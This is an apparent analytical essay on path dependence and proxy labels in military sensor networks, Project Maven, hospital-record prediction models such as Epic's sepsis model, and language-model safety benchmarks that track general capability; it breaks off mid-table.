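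Part of the argument relied on Metcalfe's law, which holds that the value of a network grows with the square of the number of its members. Ten units can form 45 pairs, while 100 units can form 4,950, or 110 times as many. But the law is based on possible connections, and most pairs of units have little to tell each other. Wilson's 2007 briefing for the US Congress, *Network Centric Operations*, cites critics who expected the law to fail in large networks, where bandwidth would run short and people would receive more information than they could absorb. Hammes, a Marine colonel, objected in his reply, *War Isn't A Rational Business*, that Cebrowski and Garstka had used studies of companies to support a claim about war.

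Kamradt and MacDonald (1998), in *The Implications of Network-Centric Warfare for United States and Multinational Military Operations*, described the planned system as a grid of sensors and a grid of weapons joined by an information network. They expected the sensor grid to depend heavily on human analysts, without whom it would produce "only data", and noted that the military had not invested enough in automating this work. The Pentagon therefore had a warning, nearly twenty years before Project Maven, that it would collect more data than it could interpret.

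### What the Pentagon bought

Many of the purchases were data links and displays. Link 16 passes radar tracks and other messages between aircraft, ships and ground units. The Navy's Cooperative Engagement Capability combines the radar data of several ships, so one ship can fire at an incoming missile that only another ship's radar can detect. Blue Force Tracker shows soldiers the positions of friendly vehicles on a digital map, and tank crews in Iraq used it to find their way through sandstorms.

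The most expensive item was the Global Information Grid, a worldwide network meant to give any user access to any data. In 2004 the Pentagon planned to spend at least $21 billion on its core through 2010. By early 2006 the estimate was about $34 billion through 2011, according to *Defense Acquisitions* (2006), a report by the GAO, the US government's audit office.

The simplest reason for keeping these systems is that they were useful. Wilson reports that networks reduced deaths from friendly fire in Afghanistan and Iraq. They showed less about the enemy, because a vehicle appears on the map only if it carries equipment that transmits its position, which insurgents did not have. Soldiers in Iraq told interviewers that they often still had to locate the enemy through close combat. A commander with a full and accurate map of friendly forces could easily overestimate how much it showed of everyone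 else.

The evidence for the broader theory was also weak. Researchers quoted by Wilson argued that the Pentagon's experiments had shown only that networks can improve something, and that the results fitted several other explanations.

Cebrowski expected the programme to last. Route Fifty's *Cebrowski calls for economic shift in Defense* (2005) reports a speech he gave as he was leaving the Pentagon's Office of Force Transformation, in which he said it was "difficult to undo the legislative and management changes" that the policy had brought. He was describing switching costs that he had helped to create. But he was predicting the survival of his own project, and by August 2006 the Pentagon was planning to dissolve his office and move its work elsewhere.

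### An earlier attempt in Vietnam

In Operation Igloo White, which began in late 1967, the US Air Force dropped microphones and vibration sensors along the Ho Chi Minh trail, the roads through Laos that North Vietnam used to supply its forces in the south. Aircraft relayed the sensors' radio signals to computers at a base in Thailand, where staff estimated the positions of convoys and directed bombers towards them.

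The Air Force judged its campaign against the trail largely by the number of trucks destroyed or damaged, and it claimed about 20,000 in the dry season of 1970 to 1971. US Senate staff reported in 1971 that the Air Force's claims for the previous year greatly exceeded the number of trucks the American embassy believed to exist in all of North Vietnam. In 1972 North Vietnam still mounted a major offensive with tanks and artillery. In *The Criminal Imprecision of Algorithmic Warfare* (2025), the anthropologist Lucy Suchman calls the operation an "infamous failure". That may be too strong, since nobody knows how many supplies would have got through without it, but the truck count was plainly a poor measure of how many did get through. When a sensor stopped detecting a truck, its signal could not show whether the truck had burned, parked or turned off the road.

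In 1969, General William Westmoreland, the Army's chief of staff, predicted that an automated battlefield was no more than ten years away. The prediction failed, but the Pentagon returned to the idea in the 1990s. Military planners seem to have kept the goal because it was attractive, and each new generation of computers made it look attainable again. The equipment already installed can't explain the return, because the new networks did not have to work with Igloo White's microphones.

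### Future Combat Systems

The Army's Future Combat Systems programme tested the idea most directly, because the Army planned to give up armour in exchange for information. RAND's *Lessons from the Army's Future Combat Systems Program* (2012), which the Army commissioned after the programme ended, calls the programme the largest and most ambitious acquisition the Army had ever planned. The Army wanted to equip whole brigades with 18 new kinds of vehicle, drone, robot, sensor and weapon, joined by a wireless network.

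The slogan was "see first, decide first, act first". An M1 Abrams tank weighs about 70 tons and can survive many hits. The new vehicles were to weigh less than 20 tons so a C-130 transport aircraft could carry them, and their crews would survive by finding the enemy before it could fire. The Army assumed its forces would have very good information about the battlefield and that most wars would be intense fights between states.

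The survival of the lightly armoured vehicles then depended on how much the sensors would reveal. Suppose 100 enemy teams with anti-tank weapons are hiding along a route. If the sensors find 95, the vehicles must survive attacks from the other five. If the sensors find 60, the vehicles must survive attacks from 40, with much less armour than the tanks they replaced. If the organisers of a wargame assume that the sensors find 95, the game may show that light vehicles win, but it cannot show that such sensors are possible.

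RAND found that the Army had made roughly this mistake. Planners had designed the wargames to raise questions, but the Army came to treat them as proof that the concept worked. It did not do the technical analysis for most requirements until after the programme formally entered development in May 2003. The Army had too few analysts to examine the assumptions, and its leaders did not readily listen to the ones it had. Planners also underestimated how much intelligence needs differ between fighting an army, whose tank columns are visible from the air, and fighting insurgents, who may look like civilians.

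RAND found path dependence inside the programme. The Army treated the C-130 weight limit as a requirement that designers could not trade off, although some people had considered it a poor choice from the beginning and experts warned that it left too little margin. Once the Army had built its other plans around the limit, it could hardly remove it without fundamental revisions. The limit also made good sensors essential, because a vehicle that light could not carry enough armour to do without them.

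The Army's cost estimate rose from about $92 billion in 2003 to about $160 billion in 2006, and the Pentagon's independent estimators put it above $200 billion. The Army restructured the programme twice. Defence secretary Robert Gates cancelled the vehicles in 2009, and the programme ended that year after the Army had spent about $18 billion. Gates objected that the designers still expected better information to make up for thinner armour, despite what the Army had learned from close fighting and roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan.

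A few parts continued under other programmes, including a small ground robot, a small drone, unattended ground sensors and equipment for connecting existing vehicles to the network. In 2011, about two years after the lighter vehicles were cancelled, the Pentagon also dropped the drone and the ground sensors, which were supposed to justify those vehicles. That left mainly the robot and the network equipment.

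The programme ended despite $18 billion in spending, which suggests that sunk costs did not govern the decision. They may have delayed it, since stopping took six years, and RAND found that the close involvement of senior leaders made it harder to adjust to bad news. But the Army was defending a plan for sensors it did not yet have, so attachment to an existing signal cannot have been the cause. RAND concluded that the Army's intent had been largely correct but that the execution had faced too many challenges.

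### Project Maven and the unwatched video

Project Maven, by contrast, began with a great deal of data and no plan for using most of it. American drones had been recording video over Afghanistan and Iraq for years. Suchman recounts in *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy* that in 2013 the director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery for the US government, described a "flood" of it. In April 2017 the deputy defence secretary, Robert Work, set up a team to turn "the enormous volume of data available" into usable intelligence. Like hospital billing records, the video was a by-product of other work, because the military had flown the drones to watch events as they happened, not to train software.

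Drone video records the shapes and movements of things visible from above, wherever somebody has pointed the camera. It does not record the insides of buildings, what happened before the drone arrived, or the voices of people on the ground. It also does not record who those people are or why they are there, though an analyst can sometimes infer this from what they do.

People had to label the video before it could be used to train a model. According to Suchman, the first training set consisted of 150,000 images labelled by hand using 38 categories. A camera recording 30 frames a second produces that many frames in less than an hour and a half, so the labelled images were a tiny fraction of what the military held. The existing archive made video the obvious place to start, but the Pentagon still had to pay for the labels.

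One of the categories was reportedly "ISIS pickup truck". A labeller can see that a vehicle is a pickup truck but has to infer that it belongs to the Islamic State, perhaps from a flag, a mounted gun, or an analyst's notes on the convoy. The label doesn't separate what the labeller saw from what they inferred. A model trained on such labels learns which trucks labellers associated with the group, and may apply that association in another town where farmers drive the same trucks.

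In *Sensing the Threat*, Pierson (2026), a former director for analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, credits Maven with succeeding where four decades of attempts had struggled. Pierson thinks it worked because the team took on one narrow job, detecting objects in video, and kept correcting the models with data from real missions. Analysts could then spend less time scanning footage and more checking what the software had found.

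In 2022 the Pentagon transferred Maven to Pierson's former agency. Maven has since become a programme of record, with a regular place in the budget, and has expanded well beyond drone video. In 2024 the software company Palantir won a $480 million contract for the Maven Smart System, which combines many kinds of data on one display and lets users query the data through a language model. Maven also supports Joint All-Domain Command and Control, an effort to connect the sensors and commanders of all the services, similar to what Cebrowski and Garstka proposed in 1998. Pierson cites a May 2026 news report that the Pentagon wanted more than $2 billion in the 2027 budget to move beyond "fragmented" versions of this joint network.

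### Suchman's objection

Suchman thinks that advocates of these systems use "accuracy" to mean both hitting the place the operator chose and being right about who is there. A weapon that hits the chosen place more reliably does not make the operator any more likely to be right about who is there. Suchman argues that more surveillance data does not settle that question either, because the military has to decide what counts as a threat before it can sort the data into categories. In *Imaginaries of omniscience* (2023), she adds that the military treats the ambiguity of life on the ground as noise, from which it expects to extract a clear signal.

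Suppose analysts label whether trucks belong to an armed group, and are right 70% of the time. A model trained on their labels agrees with them on 95% of new images. Its developers will report 95% accuracy, but the model is right about the trucks between 65% and 75% of the time, depending on how often it is right when it disagrees with the analysts. If more video labelled in the same way raises agreement to 100%, the model will be right 70% of the time. Raising that figure would require better information about who owned the trucks.

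Suchman's main evidence comes from studies of past operations. In 2010, US forces killed 23 unarmed Afghans in Uruzgan province after a network of air and ground teams, some of them watching drone video, mistook them for a threat. The journalist Azmat Khan examined more than 1,300 Pentagon assessments of reported civilian deaths from airstrikes between 2014 and 2018, and visited sites herself. She found that the military had often failed to detect civilians and to investigate on the ground afterwards. Suchman concludes that a shortage of sensors was not the problem.

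That conclusion goes a little beyond the evidence. When the military failed to detect civilians at all, a better camera or longer observation might sometimes have helped. The missing investigations are stronger evidence for it. If nobody visits the site, a mistaken identification can remain in the records as a correct one, and developers who train or test a model on those records will not discover the mistake.

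Work took the opposing view in 2021. He argued that misidentification is the biggest cause of unintended attacks, that people make such mistakes constantly, and that AI should make fewer, though he called this a hypothesis still to be proven. He could be right about objects. A tired analyst may miss a vehicle that software would find, and a second look at the image can show which was correct. But a second look can't establish a person's allegiance, so testing Work's hypothesis would require the kind of inquiry on the ground that Khan found missing.

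### Experiments before requirements

Army officials tell critics who see Future Combat Systems repeating itself that newer programmes let soldiers try the technology before anyone fixes the requirements. For Next Generation Command and Control, the Army's current attempt at a shared network, it issued a short statement of what it needed and gave prototypes to a division before writing detailed specifications. Maven's engineers had also worked this way, revising their models as analysts used them.

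This is a good answer to RAND, whose main complaint was that the Army had built untested assumptions into its requirements. If a prototype radio loses its connection in a valley, soldiers will notice within a day, and the Army can change the design before ordering thousands. It is a weaker answer to Suchman. Soldiers in an exercise can judge whether a display is quick and readable, and the organisers can check its reports because they know where every vehicle is. Nobody knows this in a real operation, so a display can do well in exercises while its labels are often wrong in the field.

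### Evidence against lock-in

The Army plans to retire 13 of its existing command systems, although it has already paid for them and trained people to use them. The plan suggests that neither sunk costs nor the installed base has determined whether the Army keeps them. It is weaker evidence than the cancellation of Future Combat Systems, because an organisation can announce a retirement long before it switches anything off. The Army could also replace all 13 displays with one that uses data from the same sensors, much as OpenAI changed coding benchmarks but kept the same source of tasks.

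Owning a stock of video has not been enough to make intelligence agencies automate most of their image analysis either. Pierson reports that they still rely mainly on people to examine images, almost nine years after Maven began. She favours faster adoption and gives no figures for the share of images that software examines, but she describes the obstacles in detail. Models need examples of unusual cases and of things easily mistaken for the object they are meant to detect, and secrecy rules often keep such images from developers. Approval procedures freeze a model once it is approved, although adversaries keep changing their equipment. Analysts are personally accountable for their judgements and have little guidance on how far to trust a model's confidence score.

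Checking images by eye may be a reasonable precaution until the agencies have rules on who is responsible for mistakes when analysts rely on software. It could also be called lock-in to an older method. Pierson comes close to that view, since she considers the technology mature and blames institutions for the delay in adopting it. She also notes that recent models need fewer hand-labelled images, which removes some of the work of switching, but analysts must still answer for mistakes.

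Her complaint about commercial satellite images fits lock-in better. Agencies still treat these images as a supplement to their own classified collection, even though they have improved greatly and are easier to share with developers. Agencies that have spent decades building secret satellites might well undervalue pictures that anyone can buy. But they also have to know where an image came from and whether it is reliable, and Pierson does not show how much of their caution this explains.

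The way the Pentagon buys is the most persistent feature of this history. In 2006, GAO found that nobody was clearly in charge of the Global Information Grid and that each service was fairly free to choose whether to invest in it, because the Pentagon organised budgets and requirements around the services' separate programmes. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendation to put someone in charge with the authority to enforce decisions. Three years later, Gunderson concluded that the principles of network-centric warfare were sound but that the Pentagon was still buying in the old, separate way. In 2026, Pierson describes services and agencies pursuing parallel projects with incompatible designs, and a new office the Pentagon is setting up to bring them together.

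The Pentagon had a better arrangement available and had accepted the advice to adopt it, so this case comes closer to lock-in than any of its decisions about a particular sensor. It is harder to say whether the change was feasible at a reasonable cost. Each service has its own budget to protect and its own urgent needs, and a radio that suits a ship may not suit an infantry squad. If the new office gets control of the money and the services' systems still cannot exchange data a few years later, the services' different needs will seem a better explanation than lock-in.

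## Hospital billing records as training data

American hospitals keep detailed electronic records both to treat patients and to get paid. AI developers train models on these records to predict who will fall ill, who needs extra care and who will soon return to hospital. Like the drone video behind Project Maven, the records are a by-product of other work. Their contents depend on insurers' rules, staff schedules and patients' access to doctors, as well as on patients' health.

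Researchers have shown several times how training on hospital billing records leads to errors in a model's predictions. Developers have usually responded by choosing a different prediction target from the same records. Whether this is lock-in depends on how much a better data source would cost.

### What the records contain

An electronic health record is a digital file of a patient's visits, diagnoses, test results, prescriptions and procedures, along with notes from doctors and nurses. US hospitals enter diagnoses as codes from a standard list called ICD-10-CM and many procedures as codes from another list, CPT. Hospitals put the same codes in their claims to insurers, so insurers hold a second, less detailed record of codes and payments.

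Diagnosis codes affect how much a hospital earns. Medicare, the US government's insurance programme for older people, pays for most hospital stays according to a diagnosis group, and recording a serious complication can move a stay into a better-paid group. Billing rules also determine what counts as a diagnosis. If doctors still think at discharge that a patient probably has a disease, a hospital is allowed to code it as if it were confirmed, but an outpatient clinic is not. Two people with the same suspected illness can therefore have different codes because only one of them stayed in hospital.

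Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, note that the date on a diabetes code is the day a doctor made the diagnosis, not the day the disease began. They add that reimbursement policies may influence the code for a visit more than the patient's reason for coming does. They also cite research in which clinics recorded far more new cases of depression once they had a financial reason to screen for it. A model trained on those records could treat the increase in screening as an increase in illness.

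In 2008, only about one US hospital in ten had a basic electronic record system. Congress changed that with the HITECH Act, part of the 2009 economic stimulus law. From 2011, Medicare and Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, made extra payments to hospitals and doctors who adopted certified systems and used them in specified ways, such as for electronic prescribing. In 2015, Medicare began cutting payments to hospitals that had not done so. By then, more than four in five of all hospitals had a basic system.

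The government paid for these systems to improve care, not to produce training data. A developer who started work a few years later found most of a measurement pipeline already built at public expense. The low price of the data can explain the developer's initial choice to use it, but the developer's own sunk costs can't.

### Predicting cost instead of illness

Many US health systems run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs. Places are limited, so the health systems use software to find candidates. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a widely used commercial product at a large academic hospital, using records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients.

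The software used a year of a patient's insurance claims, excluding race, to predict their total medical costs for the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

The score predicted cost about equally well for both groups. At the median score, care went on to cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But Black patients were sicker at the same score. At the 97th percentile, they averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, and laboratory tests showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest reasons for the lower spending including transport, the demands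 of work and child care, discrimination, and lower trust in the health system.

Suppose a programme has two places and three candidates. Anna and Beth have the same four chronic conditions. Anna sees her specialists regularly, while Beth lives far from the clinic and can't easily take time off work. Carol has only two conditions but lives near a hospital and uses it often.

| Patient | Active chronic conditions | Cost next year | Chosen by cost | Chosen by illness |
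|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 4 | $9,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Beth | 4 | $7,200 | No | Yes |
| Carol | 2 | $8,000 | Yes | No |

A perfect forecast of cost would give the places to Anna and Carol. More data or a better algorithm would not help Beth, because the software was built to predict cost, and $7,200 is the correct prediction for her. If the developer trained the same software to predict the number of active conditions, the places would go to Anna and Beth.

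Obermeyer and colleagues used the hospital's data to train three predictors in the same way but with different labels, then looked at the 3% of patients each ranked highest. Avoidable costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Label used in training | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
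| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training the model to predict chronic conditions instead of total cost made it somewhat worse at finding expensive patients but better at finding sick ones. It also nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group. Doctors had corrected little of the problem when enrolling patients. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% if patients with the same scores had been chosen at random.

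### What the manufacturer did

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found the same bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer then worked with Obermeyer's team on a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, without changing the training data or method. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. In 2019 the new label was still experimental, and they planned to develop it for a future version of the product.

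The manufacturer already held the data needed for the new label. But the label still depends partly on diagnosis codes. If Beth rarely sees a doctor, one of her four conditions may have no code, and a count of coded conditions will underestimate her needs too, though probably by less than cost does.

Developers had reason to choose cost, because one aim of the programmes was to save money and insurers record spending accurately. The industry also judged algorithms by how accurately they predicted cost, as the Society of Actuaries did when it compared ten widely used ones. A company that had switched to predicting illness would probably have done worse in that comparison, as the predictor of chronic conditions did in the table. Every company therefore had a reason to keep training on cost.

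Later research has made bad labels easier to recognise. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) presents a method for comparing possible labels and tests it on the cost example with only 1,024 patients. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) shows that giving a model more information can make its selections worse when the label is a proxy. For example, living near a specialist may raise a patient's spending without making the patient sicker. A model that predicts cost will rank Carol further ahead of Beth if it is given that information.

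Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it is supposed to measure, and the software's score was supposed to identify health needs. Obermeyer checked this in an ordinary way, by comparing how ill patients with equal scores were, and the score failed. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that cost would have passed a conventional test of construct validity. That is true if the test only checks whether cost predicts the use of health care. The more likely problem is that nobody with access to the data had published a check like Obermeyer's.

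### What the time of a blood test reveals

Laboratory results seem less exposed to billing rules than diagnosis codes because a machine measures them, but a result exists only if somebody ordered the test. Agniel and colleagues asked how much could be learned about a patient from the order alone.

The study used the records of all 669,452 eligible patients seen at two Boston hospitals in the year to July 2006, and checked whether each was still recorded as alive three years later. For each of 272 kinds of test, it compared predictions of survival based on the result with predictions based on the hour, the day of the week and the time since the patient's previous test. All the predictions also used age, sex and race.

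For 233 of the 272 tests, merely having the test in the record was associated with a patient's chance of survival. The timing of a test predicted survival more accurately than its result did for 118 of the 174 tests where the two were compared.

The white blood cell count shows how this can happen. Among patients tested at 4 am, 85.4% of those with a normal count survived. Among patients tested at 4 pm, 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count survived, as did 91.4% of those with an abnormally high one. Few people have blood taken at 4 am unless they are in hospital or a doctor is worried about them, though the hour itself did not affect anyone's health. Whether a patient was in hospital explained only part of the difference.

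Frequent testing is a similar sign. Among patients with a normal count less than a day after an earlier test, 78.9% survived. Among those who had gone at least a year without a test, more than 95% survived, even if the new count was abnormal.

Agniel and colleagues regard timing as useful information, provided researchers model it explicitly, and did not conclude that developers should remove it from the data. But a model trained on it may fail when routines change. If a hospital starts testing every inpatient at 4 am, the hour will no longer distinguish the patients whom doctors worry about. A model can also appear to predict an illness when it has only detected that a doctor suspected it.

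*Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* (2024) describes how researchers first attributed a daily rhythm in the blood sugar of critically ill patients to biology. Later work traced at least part of it to more frequent sampling of sicker patients. More recent projects try to measure this effect. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* (2026), for example, reports control analyses of how much testing patterns contribute to its model's predictions.

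### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals installed it.

Researchers usually judge such a score by the area under the curve, or AUC. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83.

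Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. At the alert level they examined, the model flagged 18% of all stays and missed two thirds of the sepsis cases. Per 1,000 stays, it flagged about 180, of which about 23 involved sepsis, and missed about 47 other sepsis cases.

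Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Much of the disagreement was about how to label sepsis cases. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the research team accepted that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but objected that "their definition of sepsis based on billing codes alone is imprecise". The Michigan team had instead used clinical signs to decide whether a patient had sepsis and when it began.

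Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 10 am and orders antibiotics, and the model's score rises at 11 am. The bill for the stay will include a code for sepsis, so a test that uses the code alone can count the high score as a success. A test that uses the clinical onset counts it as too late, because the doctor already suspected sepsis. The model's first version could cause this problem because it used antibiotic orders as an input, so its score could rise in response to a doctor's suspicion, much as with the 4 am blood tests in Boston.

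### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), the company trained it using Sepsis-3, a clinical definition agreed on by an international panel, and hospitals train it further on data from their own patients. The definition requires signs of a suspected infection, such as a laboratory culture together with antibiotics, and a measured decline in organ function at around the same time, all of which was already in the records.

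Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the new version with the old one on 227,091 visits and stays at four health systems. The new version did better at every site, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. This time the outside results were roughly in line with Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86.

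Hospitals still face many false alarms. Counting each score separately, staff would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis in the next 12 hours. At Michigan, the AUC was 0.82 when the researchers assessed whole stays, but 0.75 when they judged each score on the four hours after it. The model gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour without a particular blood test, so the study left out 9.8% to 30.1% of sepsis cases, depending on the site.

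The clinical label also depends on what doctors do. A patient who had sepsis but never received antibiotics does not count as a case. An alert could prompt a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics that later make the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They found no significant change in sepsis rates after the hospitals switched versions, which makes it less likely that alerts had a large effect on the labels.

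By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, according to Epic, but more than 100 were still using the original. This was four years after the Michigan study and almost three years after Epic released the new version.

To switch, a hospital has to train the model on its own records, choose a new alert level and check the results. Catching 60% of cases required an alert level of 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital can't copy its neighbour's setting. Some hospitals may also have had less reason to switch. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) notes that outside tests of the original gave AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

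The four health systems that switched show that switching was feasible, at least for large institutions with their own researchers. The original model is a good candidate for lock-in if the others stayed because they never looked into switching, but not if they compared the two and found too little benefit to justify the work. Nobody seems to have published their reasons.

### Models trained on Cosmos

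Epic has since trained much larger models on Cosmos, a collection of de-identified records from health systems that use its software. By August 2025, Cosmos covered more than 300 million patients. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) describes the first of these models, which was trained on records from 118 million of these patients.

The team trained the model much like a language model. They turned each patient's history into a sequence of events, such as a diagnosis, a prescription, a test result or the passage of time, and the model learned to predict the next one. Given a new patient's history, the model generates many possible futures, and the predicted probability of an event is the share of those futures that contain it. If 9 out of 60 simulated futures include an asthma diagnosis within two years, the predicted risk is 15%.

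One model can therefore answer many questions without separate training for each. Waxler and colleagues tested theirs on 78 tasks, and it generally matched or beat specialised models. Its AUC for predicting a return to hospital within 30 days was 0.770, compared with 0.717 for the best specialised model. The specialised models did better on complications in patients treated for high cholesterol.

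Diagnosis codes still define the diseases. *Curiosity-0826-4B* (Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues, November 2026) describes a successor trained and tested on records of 191 million patients, including 49 million under 18. To count as a new case of asthma, a patient needs a qualifying code from two outpatient visits, or from one hospital, emergency or urgent care visit. The model therefore predicts whether a health system will record asthma. If a child has asthma but the family can't get an appointment, a forecast of "no asthma" counts as correct.

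The same billing codes appear in the training data and the test, as with the truck labels in Project Maven. A larger model can get better at predicting what doctors and billing staff will write down, but the test can't show whether it has also got better at predicting disease.

Waxler and colleagues raise a related doubt about their model's early warnings. For most of the liver, pancreatic and rheumatic diseases they studied, the model flagged more than a quarter of patients weeks before the first recorded diagnosis. They could not tell whether these warnings reflected signs that doctors had missed or tests that doctors had ordered because they already suspected the disease. Their choice of patients may also matter, because they included only people with a certain amount of recorded care. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, found that patients in poor health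 had about five times as many days with laboratory results as healthy ones. Selecting patients with plenty of data can therefore produce a group that is sicker than the general public.

The new version depends less on billing. Epic added blood pressure, weight, more kinds of test results and recorded deaths. It also split each laboratory test into two events, the collection of the sample and the arrival of the result. The model can now treat the fact that a sample was taken and the result as separate pieces of information, which is close to what Agniel's team recommended.

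Predictions of laboratory values improved most, with the average error falling by 18% to 46%. The AUCs for new diseases in adults changed by less than 2% in either direction. Unlike a cholesterol level, a disease label depends on coding rules, so noisy labels may have held back the disease results. But Epic also changed how it represents laboratory values, and Nagarathnam and colleagues say their comparisons can't separate the causes.

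Death is a less ambiguous outcome than a billing code. The model predicted death within 30 days of a hospital admission with an AUC of 0.942. But Cosmos may miss deaths at home, and in the data those patients can look the same as patients who stopped coming. The Boston hospitals in Agniel's study reduced this problem by matching their patients to a federal list of deaths, which would presumably be harder with de-identified records.

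Nagarathnam and colleagues do not consider the model ready for routine patient care. It would first need testing on new patients, during their care, in the hospitals that intend to use it.

### Exam questions and patient care

Developers of medical language models have often tested them on exams. In *Testing and Evaluation of Health Care Applications of Large Language Models*, Bedi and colleagues (2025) reviewed 519 studies published between January 2022 and February 2024. Nearly half tested medical knowledge, for example with questions from licensing exams, and only 5% used data from real patient care. Those shares may have changed, since the studies were published well before the current models.

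Exam questions are convenient because they have agreed answers and contain nobody's private information. They are a reasonable first test, even if choosing them resembles the streetlight effect, because a model that doesn't know the dose of a common drug is unsafe in any setting. But exams leave out much of a doctor's work. An exam question presents the relevant facts in a paragraph, while in a real record they may be scattered among hundreds of irrelevant entries, or missing because nobody ordered the test.

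Newer tests resemble clinical work more closely. For OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025), 262 doctors wrote criteria for judging answers in 5,000 health conversations, and a language model checks each answer against them. Stanford University's *MedHELM* (2025) covers 121 tasks that clinicians helped define, such as summarising records and writing notes. Some of its data come from real patients and can't be made public, so outsiders can't repeat every test.

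Neither benchmark measures whether patients get better. *HealthBench* relies on doctors' opinions of what a good answer contains, and its conversations are mostly artificial. Testing whether a model's advice shortens an illness would require a trial with real patients, which could take longer than the model stays in use.

### The price of a better outcome

Developers have good reasons to keep using hospital records. Cosmos covers more patients than any research team could recruit, including people who would never join a trial, and records the care they received in ordinary hospitals.

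Better labels can be expensive or slow to obtain. The accepted standard for identifying sepsis is for doctors to read each patient's file. If a doctor spent ten minutes on each of the 227,091 visits and stays in the 2026 study, the review would take about 37,800 hours, or roughly 19 years of full-time work. A developer who wants to know whether extra care prevents kidney failure may have to follow patients for years. An automatic label that is right most of the time can therefore be the sensible choice, even for a developer that has never used one before.

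These costs do not explain why the manufacturer chose total spending to measure need, because a better label required no new data. The flaw was also foreseeable. Obermeyer and colleagues note that researchers had known for at least two decades that less money was spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs. Yet lock-in in the strict sense requires that somebody knew of a better option and failed to adopt it. The manufacturer began testing a new label once it saw the evidence, which suggests that it had not looked for the problem before. It had little reason to look, because the industry usually judged algorithms by how well they predicted cost.

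Epic likewise replaced its billing-based sepsis label with a clinical one from the same records. In both cases, the developer could change the label without abandoning the pipeline, which made the correction much easier.

Hospitals have less freedom than developers to change the pipeline. Epic limits Cosmos and the tools built on it to health systems that contribute their data. A hospital that switched to another company's record system would probably lose access to the models, however good the new system's data were.

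## Safety benchmarks and their correlation with general capability

Developers have often tested the safety of language models the way they tested medical knowledge, with fixed questions, automatic scoring and one number per model. TruthfulQA, for example, has 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, and a model gets credit for choosing the true answer. A test like this can run on the same evaluation harness as a capability test such as MMLU. It may measure much the same thing, since a model with more factual knowledge will probably choose fewer false answers.

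In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) found that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied correlated closely with general capability. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety.

### From twelve benchmarks to one correlation

The team first needed a single measure of capability. It took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and rescaled each benchmark to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A method called principal component analysis then gave each benchmark a weight, chosen so that the weighted sum spread the models out as widely as possible:

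capability = w1 × z1 + w2 × z2 + … + w12 × z12,

where each z is a rescaled score and each w a weight. With only two benchmarks that rise together, both weights would be about 0.71, and a model one standard deviation above average on both would score 1.41. In the real data, this one number captured 70.8% of the variation in the chat models' scores. Llama-3 70B scored 4.58, and the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.

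The team then compared the models' order on this measure with their order on each safety benchmark, using Spearman's rank correlation. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models, then, without ties,

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1)).

A value of 1 means the same order, −1 the reverse order, and 0 no overall relationship.

This small example uses five of the models that Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, with the science test GPQA as a proxy for capability. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what AI agents did and decides which were unsafe. In AgentHarm, the model acts as the agent and receives harmful tasks, and it scores higher the less of them it completes. Ranks are in brackets.

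| Model | GPQA | R-Judge, balanced accuracy | AgentHarm, safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 77.2% (1) | 0.76 (2) | 0.77 (2) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.1% (2) | 0.85 (1) | 0.61 (3) |
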